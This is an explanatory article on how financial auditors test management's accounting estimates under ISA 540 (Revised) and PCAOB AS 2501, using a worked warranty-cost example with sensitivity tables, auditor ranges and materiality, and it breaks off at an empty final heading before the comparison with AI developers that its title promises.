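# How financial auditors evaluate management's accounting estimates, and what outside reviewers of AI developers can learn from them

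## What is an accounting estimate, and why does an outsider have to check it?

An accounting estimate is a figure in a company's accounts that nobody can measure exactly, so the company works it out from assumptions. For example, a bank estimates how much of its lending will go unpaid, and a manufacturer estimates what it will spend on warranty repairs. The company's executives, whom auditors call management, make these estimates. An independent accounting firm, the auditor, then examines them as part of forming its opinion on the accounts as a whole. AI developers face a related problem when they judge what a model can do and whether their safeguards are sufficient, but outside reviewers of those judgements have a much shorter tradition to draw on.

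An accounting estimate is a monetary amount whose measurement is subject to "estimation uncertainty", a lack of precision that remains however well somebody makes the estimate. This definition comes from *Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* (2018), the Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants' (HKICPA) edition of ISA 540 (Revised). The edition conforms to the international text, which is set by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) and followed by auditors in many countries. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies. The definition in its *AS 2501* is a little broader because it also covers a decision to leave something out of the accounts. Under that definition, a company that records no liability for a lawsuit because it expects to win has made an accounting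 estimate, even though no number appears in its accounts.

### Three figures that nobody can look up

Most entries in a set of accounts are based on a document. If a company paid $30,000 for a van, the auditor can ask for the invoice and the bank statement. An accounting estimate has no such document, usually because the amount depends on events that haven't happened yet.

Expected loan losses are the largest accounting estimate for most banks. A bank with thousands of mortgages knows that some borrowers will stop paying, but it does not know which ones or how much it will recover from selling their houses. It has to record the expected loss now, and it normally calculates that loss with a statistical model that uses forecasts of unemployment and house prices. Management may then adjust the model's output by hand, and the industry calls this adjustment an overlay.

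Goodwill is even harder to estimate. When one company buys another for more than the value of its separate assets minus its debts, the buyer records the excess as an asset called goodwill. If the purchase disappoints, the buyer must write the goodwill down, a reduction called an impairment. To decide whether an impairment is due, management typically forecasts the cash the business will earn over many years and converts it to today's money at an interest rate that allows for risk. Nobody trades goodwill separately from the business, so there is no market price to check management's figure against.

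Warranty costs are the simplest of the three. Suppose a manufacturer sold 100,000 products this year and promised to repair any that fail. Management expects 4% to fail, which makes 4,000 repairs, and expects each repair to cost $500. The company therefore records a cost and a matching liability of $2.0 million in this year's accounts, even if no customer has yet sent anything back. The $2.0 million is management's point estimate, the single figure it puts in the accounts out of all those it might have defended.

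Auditors look for a method, data and assumptions in every estimate, and even this simple calculation has all three. The method is multiplication. The data, meaning information that somebody can observe directly or get from outside the company, is the number of products sold, which the auditor can check against sales records. The 4% failure rate and the $500 repair cost are assumptions. Past repair bills may inform them, but each involves a judgement about repairs that have not happened. Both are significant assumptions because a modest change in either changes the result a lot. Changing the failure rate by one percentage point changes the estimate by 1,000 repairs, or $500,000.

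Estimation uncertainty varies widely. A company that owns a few shares in a large listed firm can value them at the day's market price with almost no doubt, though a very large holding, or one the company may not freely sell, can need an adjustment. Only some estimates can later be checked against an actual outcome. In a few years the manufacturer will know what the repairs cost. An estimate of what buyers would have paid for an asset on 31 December cannot be checked this way, because a sale the following summer at another price may only show that buyers changed their minds. Auditors have to give their opinion within months of the year's end, so they cannot wait for the outcome even when there will be one.

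### Why management cannot simply settle the figure

Management is the obvious party to make the estimate because it has the engineers' test reports and the customers' complaints, and it knows whether the factory has switched to a cheaper supplier. An outside auditor will never know the product as well.

Management also has a stake in the estimate. If it assumes that 3% of the products will fail instead of 4%, the warranty cost drops to $1.5 million and this year's profit rises by $500,000. If 4% fail after all, the other $500,000 is charged in a later year. In a very good year, management may instead set aside too much and release the surplus when profits are low. Examples in the HKICPA text of what may sway management include the wish to reach a profit target or a capital ratio, which is a measure of a bank's financial cushion that its supervisors watch. Some supervisors also press banks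 to hold larger loan-loss provisions than the accounting rules require.

Auditors call any such lack of neutrality management bias, and it need not be deliberate. An executive who has spent two years on a product may sincerely believe that it rarely breaks. Where management does intend to mislead, the bias is fraud. The more judgement a figure requires, the more room there is for either kind of bias. Auditors can check a count of products sold against the sales records, but they can't check an estimated failure rate against failures that haven't happened yet. For this reason, the PCAOB's fact sheet *Adoption of an Auditing Standard on Accounting Estimates, Including Fair Value Measurements* (2018) counts estimates among the areas of greatest risk in an audit.

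Investors and lenders see only the published accounts and have no way to question the 4%, so the auditor questions it for them. Under the rules, management makes the estimate and the auditor only judges it, because an auditor who supplied the number would be checking its own work.

### What the auditor has to establish

An auditor judges a company's accounts against a financial reporting framework, the accounting rules the company must follow. Most large companies use either US GAAP, the American rules, or IFRS, the international ones. A misstatement is a difference between what the accounts contain and what the framework requires. It may come from error or fraud. In estimates, it is often a judgement by management that the auditor finds unreasonable.

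Auditors use a threshold called materiality, which is the size above which an error could be expected to influence people who rely on the accounts. In the US, the legal idea comes from the Supreme Court. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* quotes the court's test, under which a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very probably have seen it as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. Auditors turn this into an amount of money for each company. Assume that the manufacturer's auditor has set materiality at $500,000. A common rule of thumb, 5% of profit before tax, would give that amount for a company that earns $10 million before tax.

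The warranty estimate is therefore sensitive to the failure rate. A change of one percentage point moves it by $500,000, which is the materiality threshold. If the framework, properly applied, called for 5%, the accounts would be materially misstated. Smaller misstatements can matter too. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment*, which covers evaluating audit results, auditors consider uncorrected misstatements both individually and together, and look at their nature as well as their size. Understating the warranty liability by $300,000 would not reach the threshold on its own, but it would when combined with a $250,000 shortfall elsewhere. A much smaller amount can matter if it turns a loss into a profit.

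Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor's objective is to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, which means a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. This requires "sufficient appropriate evidence". "Sufficient" refers to the quantity of evidence and "appropriate" to its quality, that is, its relevance and the reliability of its source. For the 4% estimate, three years of repair records would be stronger evidence than a product manager's claim that the new model is sturdy.

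The greater the risk of a material misstatement, the more persuasive the auditor's evidence has to be. That evidence includes whatever contradicts management, and ISA 540 (Revised) bars auditors from designing tests that tend to find supporting evidence and miss contradictory evidence.

### Who writes the rules, and how they came about

The American rules on estimates began as the profession's own. When the PCAOB was new, in April 2003, it took over a body of existing standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants on an interim basis. Three of them dealt with estimates. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Auditing Standard 2501* (2019), the general one dated from April 1988, one on derivatives and other investments from September 2000, and one on fair value from January 2003. (Fair value is, roughly, the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale on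 the date of the accounts. The SEC is the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, which oversees the PCAOB and must approve its standards.)

By the 2010s this patchwork looked inadequate. Accounting frameworks increasingly required estimates, often with a large effect on reported profit, and the PCAOB's inspectors kept finding poor audit work on them at both large and small firms. The board's staff published a consultation paper in August 2014, and a formal proposal followed in June 2017. On 20 December 2018 the board adopted a single standard, the new AS 2501, to replace all three. The SEC approved it on 1 July 2019, for audits of financial years ending on or after 15 December 2020.

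Much of the change was meant to make auditors more sceptical. According to the SEC, the PCAOB replaced words such as "corroborate" with "evaluate" and "compare" for this reason. A related amendment requires the senior members of an audit team to discuss how management could manipulate the accounts through biased estimates. Only four organisations wrote to the SEC about the final text, and all four broadly supported it. The one notable complaint, from a centre at the US Chamber of Commerce, was about the burden on smaller audit firms, and the SEC did not change the effective date.

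The IAASB approved ISA 540 (Revised) at almost the same time, in June 2018, and published it that October, for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2019. The IAASB (2018) said the immediate reason was that banks and insurers were moving to new accounting standards for loan losses and insurance contracts, which required far more forecasting. Criticism from audit inspectors also contributed. The revised standard requires auditors to consider how complex and subjective an estimate is, as well as how uncertain, and to adjust their work accordingly. The warranty estimate would need fairly modest testing, while a bank's loan-loss model would need a great deal.

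The IAASB is now checking whether the revision worked. Its *Post-Implementation Review of ISA 540 (Revised)* (2026) invited comments until 15 June 2026 and left every result open, from new rules to no action. Audit regulators replied through their international forum, IFIAR. According to the Swiss regulator's summary, RAB-ASR's *IFIAR issues a statement* (2026), they credited the standard with greater clarity but still found estimates among the parts of an audit most prone to deficiencies. The European accountants' federation was more positive. Accountancy Europe's *Post-implementation review survey ISA 540* said the standard had broadly met its aim, but raised practical difficulties such as scaling the work down for simple estimates. The review was still before the IAASB's board in September. In the United States, the PCAOB's online agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related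 Activities*, listed a project on the fraud standard in late November 2026 but none on AS 2501.

### Three ways to test an estimate, and what "reasonable" means

AS 2501 and ISA 540 (Revised) give auditors the same three approaches, to use alone or in combination. They can test how management reached its figure by examining the method, the data and the significant assumptions. They can develop a figure or range of their own and compare management's figure with it. They can also look at events after the date of the accounts, such as the repairs that customers claimed in the first weeks of the new year. Under AS 2501, the American standard, the auditor's understanding of the company's process has to inform the choice of approach.

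Whichever approach auditors take, the IAASB has them decide at the end whether the estimate is "reasonable in the context of the applicable financial reporting framework". Here "reasonable" means that management applied the framework's requirements appropriately, not that the estimate comes out about right. These requirements cover the choice of method, assumptions and data, the choice of the point estimate, and what the company tells readers about the uncertainty. To apply them appropriately, management must comply with them and make judgements that fit the purpose of the measurement. The PCAOB words this slightly differently and has auditors ask whether an estimate conforms to the framework and is "reasonable in the circumstances".

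Suppose that 6% of the manufacturer's products eventually fail and the repairs cost $3.0 million. The accounts were $1.0 million short, twice materiality, but they may have contained no misstatement. If the repair records at the year's end supported a 4% rate, and nothing that management knew or should have known suggested a higher one, the estimate was reasonable when it was made and the auditor was right to accept it. But if management picked 4% because that rate would let the company hit its profit target, the estimate had no proper basis under the framework, even if exactly 4,000 products fail.

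## How do auditors test the way management reached its figure?

An auditor who tests management's process checks where each number in the company's calculation came from and why management combined the numbers as it did. For the warranty estimate, the calculation is 100,000 products × a 4% failure rate × $500 per repair, or $2.0 million. According to the HKICPA text of ISA 540 (Revised), this approach suits estimates that cover many small, similar items, as warranty repairs do. It also suits estimates whose method the accounting framework prescribes, and companies whose earlier estimates give the auditor reason to trust their process.

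### Method and data

The method has to fit both the accounting framework and the item being estimated. Some frameworks prescribe a method, or at least the type of figure required, such as the most likely outcome or a probability-weighted average, while others leave the choice to management. A single failure rate for all 100,000 products is easy to defend if the products are alike, but if half are kettles and half are ovens, the auditor would expect separate calculations.

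Auditors look especially closely at changes of method. Suppose that last year the manufacturer estimated repairs model by model, and this year it used one average rate. That may be sensible if all the models now share the same motor. If the products haven't changed and the switch cuts the liability by $400,000, the auditor has reason to suspect bias or a misstatement. Under the PCAOB's AS 2501, the auditor also asks management to explain its choice of method when it knows that another would have given a very different result.

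The auditor then checks the arithmetic. This takes a few minutes for the warranty estimate, but a bank's loan-loss model can take specialists weeks. They look at whether the bank validated the model before using it, how its past output compares with actual losses, and who can alter it. They also check that data and assumptions pass through each stage of the calculation without accidental changes. If management has added an overlay, the auditor needs to know why the model's own output was not good enough.

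Data is easier to test than judgement because somebody has usually written it down. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, the auditor tests whether the company's records are accurate and complete, or tests the controls meant to ensure this. To check accuracy, the auditor can pick repairs from the warranty records and trace each one to a bill. To check completeness, the auditor must work in the other direction, from the workshop's job sheets to the records, because a repair missing from the records makes the failure rate look too low. The records must also be detailed enough, since a yearly total of repair spending doesn't show how often a particular model breaks.

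Data can be accurate but unsuitable for the estimate. Three years of repair records for a discontinued model may be of little use in predicting repairs to its replacement. If the company has extended its warranty from two years to three, a failure rate taken from two-year warranties will leave out the third year's repairs. The auditor therefore reads the warranty contract as well as the repair records. If management has changed its source of data since last year, the auditor asks why.

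### Which assumptions deserve the most work

The PCAOB gives four marks of a significant assumption, any of which would ordinarily be enough:

- A small change in the assumption can change the estimate a lot.
- The assumption is open to manipulation or bias.
- It involves data that nobody can observe, or the company's own adjustments to data that people can observe.
- It depends on the company's intent and ability to do something.

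The international definition is shorter. Under ISA 540 (Revised), an assumption is significant if a reasonable variation in it would materially affect the estimate. Auditors can find out with a sensitivity analysis, which means changing one assumption at a time, or several together, and seeing how far the result moves. For the warranty estimate, in millions of dollars, it looks like this:

| Failure rate | $500 per repair | $560 per repair | $625 per repair |
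|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.50 | 1.68 | 1.88 |
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| 4.5% | 2.25 | 2.52 | 2.81 |
| 5% | 2.50 | 2.80 | 3.13 |

The estimate would rise by $500,000, the materiality threshold, if either the repair cost rose by $125 or the failure rate rose by one percentage point. Both are 25% increases, so proportionally the estimate is equally sensitive to both. But the auditor can check the repair cost against hundreds of recent bills, where an error of $125 would be hard to miss. The auditor therefore does the most work on the failure rate, which could easily be wrong by a point because the product has been on sale for less than a year.

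Management should have done this analysis itself. Under AS 2501, the auditor should find out how management examined other reasonably likely outcomes for critical accounting estimates, which are highly uncertain and have a material effect on the company's results. If management tried only 3.9% and 4.1%, the obvious question is why it left out 5%. According to the PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), inspectors of firms that audit smaller companies commonly found that auditors had not identified the significant assumptions or did not understand how management had analysed sensitivity.

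### Is 4% reasonable?

Management needs a reasonable basis for the 4%, including a reason for choosing it over other rates. Auditors prefer a record made at the time of the decision to an explanation prepared after they ask. The Center for Audit Quality's *Understanding the Auditing Requirements for Accounting Estimates and the Use of Specialists* (2020), a guide for auditors and finance executives, advises companies to expect auditors to ask for such records and for the reasons behind any change in methods, assumptions or data.

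For the warranty estimate, the auditor would ask for failure rates by model and month of manufacture, the engineers' test reports, the log of customer complaints, and the paper in which somebody proposed 4%. The auditor would then compare the 4% with several things:

- **Experience.** Earlier models may have failed at close to 4%, which supports the estimate only if the new product resembles them.
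- **Outside conditions and the market.** A trade body may have reported a defect in a component that the whole industry uses.
- **The company's own plans.** If the service department has budgeted for 5,000 repairs on these products, it is working with a 5% failure rate.
- **Other estimates in the accounts.** If management has written down unsold stock because of a faulty part, it can't ignore the same part when it estimates warranty repairs.

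According to the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA), management tends to base warranty estimates on past experience and often keeps the same basis year after year. The PCAOB has auditors allow for changes in conditions when they use historical data, but those changes can be hard to see from repair records alone.

Suppose the factory switched to a cheaper motor halfway through the year. In the engineers' tests, 4% of products with the old motor failed, as did 5% of those with the new one. Half of the 100,000 products contain the new motor, so the company should expect 2,000 failures among products with the old motor and 2,500 among those with the new one. The overall rate is then 4.5%, which raises the estimate to $2.25 million. An auditor who proposes 4.5% also needs a reasonable basis for it, and would want to know how many products the engineers tested and whether the tests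 resembled ordinary use.

This finding would lead the auditor to question management more closely about the rest of the calculation. It would not show a material misstatement on its own, because the $250,000 gap is half of materiality.

### When the figure depends on what management plans to do

Some assumptions depend on what management plans to do. Suppose recent repair bills average $560, but management uses $500 because it plans to open its own workshop in the spring and stop paying outside repairers. If the framework allows management to take the plan into account, the auditor has to decide whether the company intends to carry it out and is able to.

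When an estimate depends on a company's plan, AS 2501 directs the auditor to consider whether the company has carried out its past plans, what it has put in writing, its reasons for the plan, and its ability to carry it out. For the workshop, the auditor looks for board minutes, an approved budget and enough cash, and asks whether the company opened the last facility it announced. The auditor also checks for legal or contractual restrictions, such as a contract with the company's outside repairers that runs for two more years. If the plan depends on a landlord or a supplier, the auditor checks whether that party has committed itself.

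The IAASB's *ISA 540 (Revised) Implementation* (2020), a set of worked examples, describes a camera manufacturer that counts on revenue from a camera it has not finished designing. The company plans to launch the camera in 18 months and build it in its existing plant. The auditor examines how past launches went, interviews the executives in charge of development and manufacturing, reads the approved plans, and asks why the company isn't buying new machinery. The auditor also checks whether development stayed on schedule in the months after the year's end. On this evidence, the auditor accepts that the company can deliver the camera. For fair value estimates, however, the owner's plans for an asset may be irrelevant, because fair value usually depends on what buyers in the market would assume.

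Now suppose the auditor finds no budget for the workshop and no lease. The evidence then supports $560 per repair, which alone adds $240,000 to the estimate. The higher failure rate alone added $250,000. Each change is below materiality, and so is their sum of $490,000. But the estimate multiplies the two assumptions, so at 4.5% and $560 it comes to $2.52 million. That is $520,000 above management's figure, and the accounts would be materially misstated. Auditors therefore have to evaluate significant assumptions in combination as well as singly.

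### Looking for evidence against management

An auditor who asked the product manager for documents supporting the 4% figure could easily have missed the change of motor, because the manager could have handed over three years of accurate repair records for the old one.

A request like that conflicts with the rule in ISA 540 (Revised) against tests that favour supporting evidence. Following the rule often means going to several sources, inside and outside the company. For the warranty estimate, the auditor might ask the engineers for all their test results and read the complaints log and independent product reviews. The HKICPA text adds that auditors need not search for every possible source, so they have to judge when to stop.

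When evidence from two sources conflicts, AS 1105 requires the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict and to consider whether it affects other parts of the audit. For example, if repair records show 4% and engineers' tests show 5%, the auditor has to resolve the difference before signing.

Asking management isn't enough either, because under the same standard, questions put to company staff are never sufficient evidence by themselves. Yet PCAOB inspectors often found that auditors of smaller companies had only asked questions or redone the arithmetic. Others had traced an assumption to a data source without checking whether the assumption was reasonable. Recalculating the $2.0 million confirms the multiplication but provides no evidence for the 4%.

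### Experts on both sides

Companies often hire specialists for difficult estimates, such as actuaries for pensions and petroleum engineers for oil reserves, but management remains responsible for the estimates. If an engineering consultancy supplied the 4% and management used it, ISA 540 (Revised) treats it as management's assumption, and the auditor tests it accordingly.

The auditor also evaluates the specialist. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) lists four factors that determine how much evidence the auditor needs: the risk of a material misstatement, the importance of the specialist's work to the auditor's conclusion, the specialist's skill, and the company's ability to influence the specialist's judgement. In one example, a skilled reserve engineer reports to an oil company's chief financial officer, and the engineer's pay depends largely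 on the company's earnings. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence in that case than for an experienced actuary at a respected outside firm with no other ties to its client.

Auditors have to test the data that the company supplied, evaluate the significant assumptions and decide whether the method was appropriate, but they don't have to redo the specialist's work. PCAOB staff found that some auditors had only put the specialist's report in the file. Others had tested the financial data but not the geological data or employee records on which the result also depended.

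Auditors also use their own specialists, since few accountants can judge a motor test or an oil field. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1210*, when a specialist hired by the auditor helps test management's process, the work must meet the same AS 2501 requirements that apply to the auditor. The audit partner remains responsible for evaluating the result. In the camera manufacturer example, a valuation specialist from the audit firm examines the interest rate management used to convert future cash into today's money. The auditor then assesses the specialist's findings and follows up on the open questions.

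### Testing the company's own checks

A company's internal controls are the checks it runs on itself. For example, the manufacturer might require somebody outside the sales department to approve the failure rate, or reconcile its warranty records with the workshop's bills every month. Under ISA 540 (Revised), auditors must test such controls if they intend to rely on them, or if testing the figures directly can't provide enough evidence on its own. The second situation is common with banks' loan-loss models, which draw on a very large number of electronic records.

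Controls help less where an estimate depends mainly on judgement. A control that keeps data intact on its way into a model is fairly easy to design, but a control against optimism usually depends on a person whom management may be able to bypass or overrule. Testing the approval of the failure rate might show that the right director signed the form every December, but the director may have been as optimistic as everyone else.

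In another of the IAASB's examples, a small camera shop has to estimate how far its unsold cameras have lost value. A junior employee records competitors' prices in a spreadsheet, management checks a sample, and the owner approves the discounts. The auditor concludes that these controls were not designed to catch wrong assumptions about future sales, so tests the figures directly.

### When management has not dealt with the uncertainty

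Even when every assumption is defensible, management has to choose one figure. The auditor considers whether management understood how widely the outcome could vary, had a good reason for choosing its figure, and described the uncertainty fairly in the accounts. If management thought that anything from 3.8% to 5% was possible and chose 4%, it should be able to explain why.

If management has not taken appropriate steps, ISA 540 (Revised) requires the auditor first to ask it to do more, such as running the calculation with the new motor's failure rate, reconsidering its figure or telling readers more about the uncertainty. If the response falls short, the auditor develops an independent figure or range, as far as practicable. Independence rules can restrict this, because an auditor must not take over management's job. If the auditor can't develop a figure, the gap in the evidence may affect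 the audit opinion. Whatever management's response, the auditor also considers whether the episode reveals a weakness in the company's controls and, if so, reports it to management and those who oversee management.

Management often agrees to a correction the first time the auditor asks. The camera shop had made no allowance for two models that competitors were selling for less, and it had sold neither in over a month. It agreed to write them down. The auditor had tested the prices of a sample of other cameras and found no wider problem, so the omission did not count as a significant control weakness.

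The camera manufacturer had a larger problem. It was losing customers to phones, yet its revenue forecast was more optimistic than published industry forecasts and its own recent results. The auditor asked for further reasons and documents. Management reviewed the forecast, agreed that it was too high and lowered it, which materially increased the write-down of the company's plant.

### What the approach can miss

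Auditors who test management's process start from management's model, and this can affect their judgement. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2019), the PCAOB warned that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. An auditor who starts from management's failure rate of 4% tends to ask whether 4% is defensible, while someone who had never seen that figure would have to work out the rate and might arrive at 5%. Some auditors reduce this risk by forming their own expectation of a significant assumption while they test the process.

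That does not help with a factor that management left out. Suppose one repair in ten doesn't last and the company has to fix the product again at the same cost. This adds 10%, or $200,000, to the original estimate, and management's calculation doesn't allow for it. The 4% and the $500 could both be right. An auditor who used management's formula could test both figures thoroughly, or even replace them with independent ones, and still miss the second repairs.

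## How do auditors build a range of their own, and what follows when it is wide?

An auditor can estimate the warranty cost independently, instead of testing management's calculation, and compare the result with management's $2.0 million. Because the auditor has to decide what belongs in the estimate, they are more likely to notice the repeat repairs that management left out. Under AS 2501, the result is an independent expectation, which can be a single figure or a range. Under ISA 540 (Revised), it is an auditor's point estimate or an auditor's range. The auditor uses it only for comparison, and it does not go into the accounts.

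The calculation doesn't have to be wholly independent. Under the PCAOB's definition, auditors use "some or all" of their own methods, data and assumptions, and may take the rest from the company. They must also consider the company's process and significant assumptions, so that they don't overlook a factor that matters. As a result, they have usually seen management's figure before they calculate their own, and may anchor on it.

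### When and how auditors do their own calculation

The HKICPA text describes several situations that may call for auditors to build their own range. Last year's estimates may have been so inaccurate that the auditor doesn't expect this year's process to be effective, or the company's controls over that process may be weak. Events since the year's end may contradict management's figure. Management may have failed to deal with the uncertainty. Good alternative data may also be available, such as a trade body's figures on how often similar products fail.

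The easiest way to build a range is to keep management's model and change its inputs, such as the failure rate in the warranty estimate. This is a good test of the 4%, but it would still miss the repeat repairs.

A different method can catch them. Suppose the company spent $24 on warranty repairs for every unit it sold of an earlier model. Multiplying by 100,000 gives $2.4 million, which allows for repeat repairs even if the auditor never thought of them, because the company paid for those too. But the new model may not resemble the old one. For a bank's loan losses, the auditor might run a commercial model or one the audit firm built, and might hire a specialist to run it or supply the assumptions.

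Auditors can also look at comparable transactions, which is often the best approach for assets that people trade. If an identical bond was sold on the last day of the year, its price is strong evidence. If only similar bonds were sold, the PCAOB has the auditor examine how the price supplier chose them and decided that they were comparable. If there were no recent trades, the auditor evaluates the valuation method and its inputs. The auditor also checks whether the company's management can influence the supplier. When two suppliers disagree, the HKICPA text suggests finding out why, since one may be using current prices and the other future ones. If the auditor and the company buy their prices from the same supplier, a match between those prices is weak evidence that the company's price is right.

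Anything the auditor takes from the company has to pass the same tests as when the auditor is testing management's process. Otherwise both estimates can contain the same error. If the sales records omit 5,000 products, both will be too low, and they may still agree. Information from third parties also has to be relevant and reliable.

The auditor doesn't always need to estimate the whole amount. If only one input is in doubt, such as the failure rate, a range for that input may be enough. The choice between a single figure and a range depends mostly on how much the reasonable answers vary, and a single figure works well when they vary little.

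### A range for the warranty estimate

Suppose that this time the company has signed a lease and approved a budget for the workshop, so the auditor finds the plan to open it credible. Based on quotes for parts and wages, a repair would cost between $480 and $520. Suppose also that repairs last, so the auditor can ignore repeat repairs.

The failure rate is harder. The engineers' tests gave 4% for the half of the products with the old motor and 5% for the half with the new one. But a competitor that puts the new motor in a similar product has reported 8%. The auditor examines both sources, finds both sound, and cannot tell which is the better guide. With 5% for the new motor, the overall rate is 4.5%. With 8%, it is 6%. The two ends of the range are therefore:

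- Low end: 100,000 × 4.5% × $480 = $2.16 million
- High end: 100,000 × 6% × $520 = $3.12 million

Under both standards, the range may include only amounts that are reasonable under the financial reporting framework and that the auditor can support with sufficient appropriate evidence. The auditor doesn't need separate evidence for $2.4 million or $2.9 million. According to the HKICPA text, auditors are likely to gather evidence that both ends are reasonable, which supports the amounts between them. But the low end combines the lowest failure rate with the lowest repair cost, so the auditor should also ask whether both of those assumptions could plausibly be right at once.

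The range contains the estimates that a careful person could defend at the year's end under the framework's requirements, not every possible outcome. If a whole batch of motors proves faulty, the repairs could cost $5 million, but that possibility alone does not put $5 million in the range. Some frameworks, for example, ask for a probability-weighted average. The range then consists of the averages that the evidence supports, and it will usually be much narrower than the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

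### Measuring from the nearest end

Management's $2.0 million is below the range. Under both ISA 540 (Revised) and the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the misstatement is the difference between management's figure and the nearest amount in the range. Here that is $2.16 million, so the misstatement is $160,000. Other figures would have given other results:

| Management's figure | Position | Misstatement |
|---|---|---|
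| $1.6 million | Below the range | $560,000 |
| $2.0 million | Below the range | $160,000 |
| $2.2 million | Inside the range | None |
| $3.4 million | Above the range | $280,000 |

A misstatement of $160,000 is about a third of the $500,000 materiality threshold. The auditor tells management, which can correct it. If management refuses, the auditor adds it to the other uncorrected misstatements.

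If auditors measured from the middle of the range, $2.64 million, management's figure would be $640,000 too low, which is more than materiality. They measure from the nearest end instead because they have already accepted every amount in the range as reasonable and so have no grounds for insisting on the middle. Management can therefore remove the misstatement by raising its figure to $2.16 million, the lowest cost the auditor will accept.

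If management's figure had been $2.2 million, there would ordinarily be no misstatement, even though that is $440,000 below the middle of the range. The PCAOB states that when a recorded estimate is reasonable and follows the accounting framework, its distance from the amount best supported by the evidence does not ordinarily count as an error. The $2.2 million figure might still fail to follow the framework, because management could have reached it by assuming a 4% failure rate and repairs at $550, and the auditor's evidence supports neither assumption. A figure so close to one end may also be a sign of bias, especially if management's other estimates lean the same way.

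The rule is stricter when the auditor's evidence supports a single amount. If the competitor's 8% had been irrelevant and the evidence had supported 4.5% and $500, the auditor's point estimate would have been $2.25 million. Under ISA 540 (Revised), the full $250,000 difference from management's figure would then have been a misstatement.

Because of the nearest-end rule, the end of the range closest to management's figure deserves the most work. If the auditor had started the range at a 4% failure rate without evidence for it, the low end would have fallen to $1.92 million, and management's $2.0 million would have passed. If instead the engineers had tested the new motor only under light use, and the lowest rate the auditor could support for it was 7%, the overall rate would have been at least 5.5%, the low end would have risen to $2.64 million, and the accounts would have been materially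 misstated. The high end would have been the same in both cases. Both standards rule out amounts that the evidence doesn't support, because an auditor could otherwise avoid an argument with management by including a few low ones.

### When the range is wider than materiality

The warranty range is $960,000 wide, about 1.9 times materiality. Two manufacturers with identical products and evidence could record $2.16 million and $3.12 million, and an auditor could accept both. Yet the auditor would treat a $500,000 error from miscounting the products sold as material.

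For banks the gap can be much larger. Suppose a bank has $50 billion of loans and a pre-tax profit of $400 million, and its auditor sets materiality at 5% of that profit, or $20 million. If the evidence supports expected losses of anywhere from 0.90% to 1.14% of the loans, the auditor's range runs from $450 million to $570 million. The $120 million width is less than a quarter of a percent of the loans, but it is six times materiality and 30% of the bank's profit. This happens because materiality is based on profit, while the uncertainty depends on the size of the loan book, which is far bigger.

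The old ISA 540 treated a range as ordinarily adequate once the auditor had narrowed it to performance materiality or less. (Performance materiality is a working threshold that auditors set below materiality to leave room for errors they haven't found.) But the IAASB accepted that narrowing a range that far was impossible in some industries. The revised standard has no such benchmark. According to the HKICPA text, a range of several times materiality can be appropriate, particularly in banking and insurance.

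However, the auditor can't simply accept a wide range, which may mean that the estimate is very uncertain or that the auditor hasn't done enough work. Under the HKICPA text, the auditor reconsiders whether the evidence supports the amounts inside the range. For the warranty estimate, the obvious step is to find out why the competitor's motors fail more often. If the competitor runs them at a higher speed, its 8% rate may be a poor guide to this product's. If the highest supportable rate for the new motor then fell to 6%, the overall rate would be 5% at most. The range would shrink to $2.16 million to $2.6 million, and its width of $440,000 would be less than materiality.

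Sometimes no further work will narrow the range. Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, examined estimates reported by public companies and found that fair values and other estimates based on management's own models and inputs contained uncertainty "many times greater than materiality". Changes in these estimates often pass through net income, so the same uncertainty affects earnings per share, which many investors treat as precise. Christensen and colleagues argued that accounting rules, auditing standards and regulators together required more assurance on such estimates than auditors might be able to give, though they did not dispute the value of audits, fair value accounting or modern valuation techniques. They discussed changing the form of the accounts and the auditing standards.

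An auditor can give a high level of confidence that the bank's loan losses lie within a range the evidence supports, but nobody could give the same confidence that the estimate is right to within $20 million. A reader who sees one figure and a clean audit opinion may assume the auditor has confirmed the figure that precisely.

Bell and Griffin's *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012) proposed that companies disclose how accurate management's past estimates had been and how uncertain its current ones were, and that auditors change both their work and what they tell readers. A record of past accuracy would be especially useful to outsiders, who rarely see a company's earlier estimates compared with what happened. It would be harder to supply for estimates that nobody can ever check against an outcome, such as many fair values.

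One experiment suggests that auditors may treat extra disclosure as a substitute for a better number. In *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions*, Griffin (2010) asked auditors to decide whether to make a client adjust a fair value. The study, which the *Journal of Accounting Research* published in 2014, varied how subjective the inputs were, how imprecise the result was, and whether the client had added extra disclosure. Auditors were most likely to require an adjustment when the value was both subjective and imprecise, but not once the client had added the disclosure. The experiment left out much of a real audit, including the fee and the relationship with the client.

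Better rules for auditors won't remove the problem either. The PCAOB amended its standards on specialists when it adopted the new AS 2501, but *Division of Labor Between Auditors and Valuation Specialists* predicted that the amendments would change little, partly because they couldn't reduce the uncertainty inherent in fair values.

### What the company has to tell readers

The IAASB adopted part of the disclosure answer. Under ISA 540 (Revised), an auditor who uses a range must also gather evidence on the company's disclosures about the uncertainty. These disclosures matter more as the range widens. When the range is several times materiality, the auditor considers whether the notes to the accounts convey both the high uncertainty and the range of possible outcomes.

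The required contents of the notes depend on the financial reporting framework. The notes typically identify the amount as an estimate, explain management's method and its limits, and describe the most important assumptions. For the manufacturer, a useful note would explain that half of the products contain a new motor with a short track record, and that each additional percentage point in the failure rate adds about $500,000 to the cost. Saying that actual costs may differ from estimates would not help readers, because that is true of every company.

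Where a reporting framework requires the accounts to give a fair presentation, the auditor may conclude that a very uncertain estimate needs more disclosure in the notes than the specific rules require. If management refuses to add it, the auditor may find the accounts materially misstated, even though the estimate is within the auditor's range.

### What the auditor tells readers

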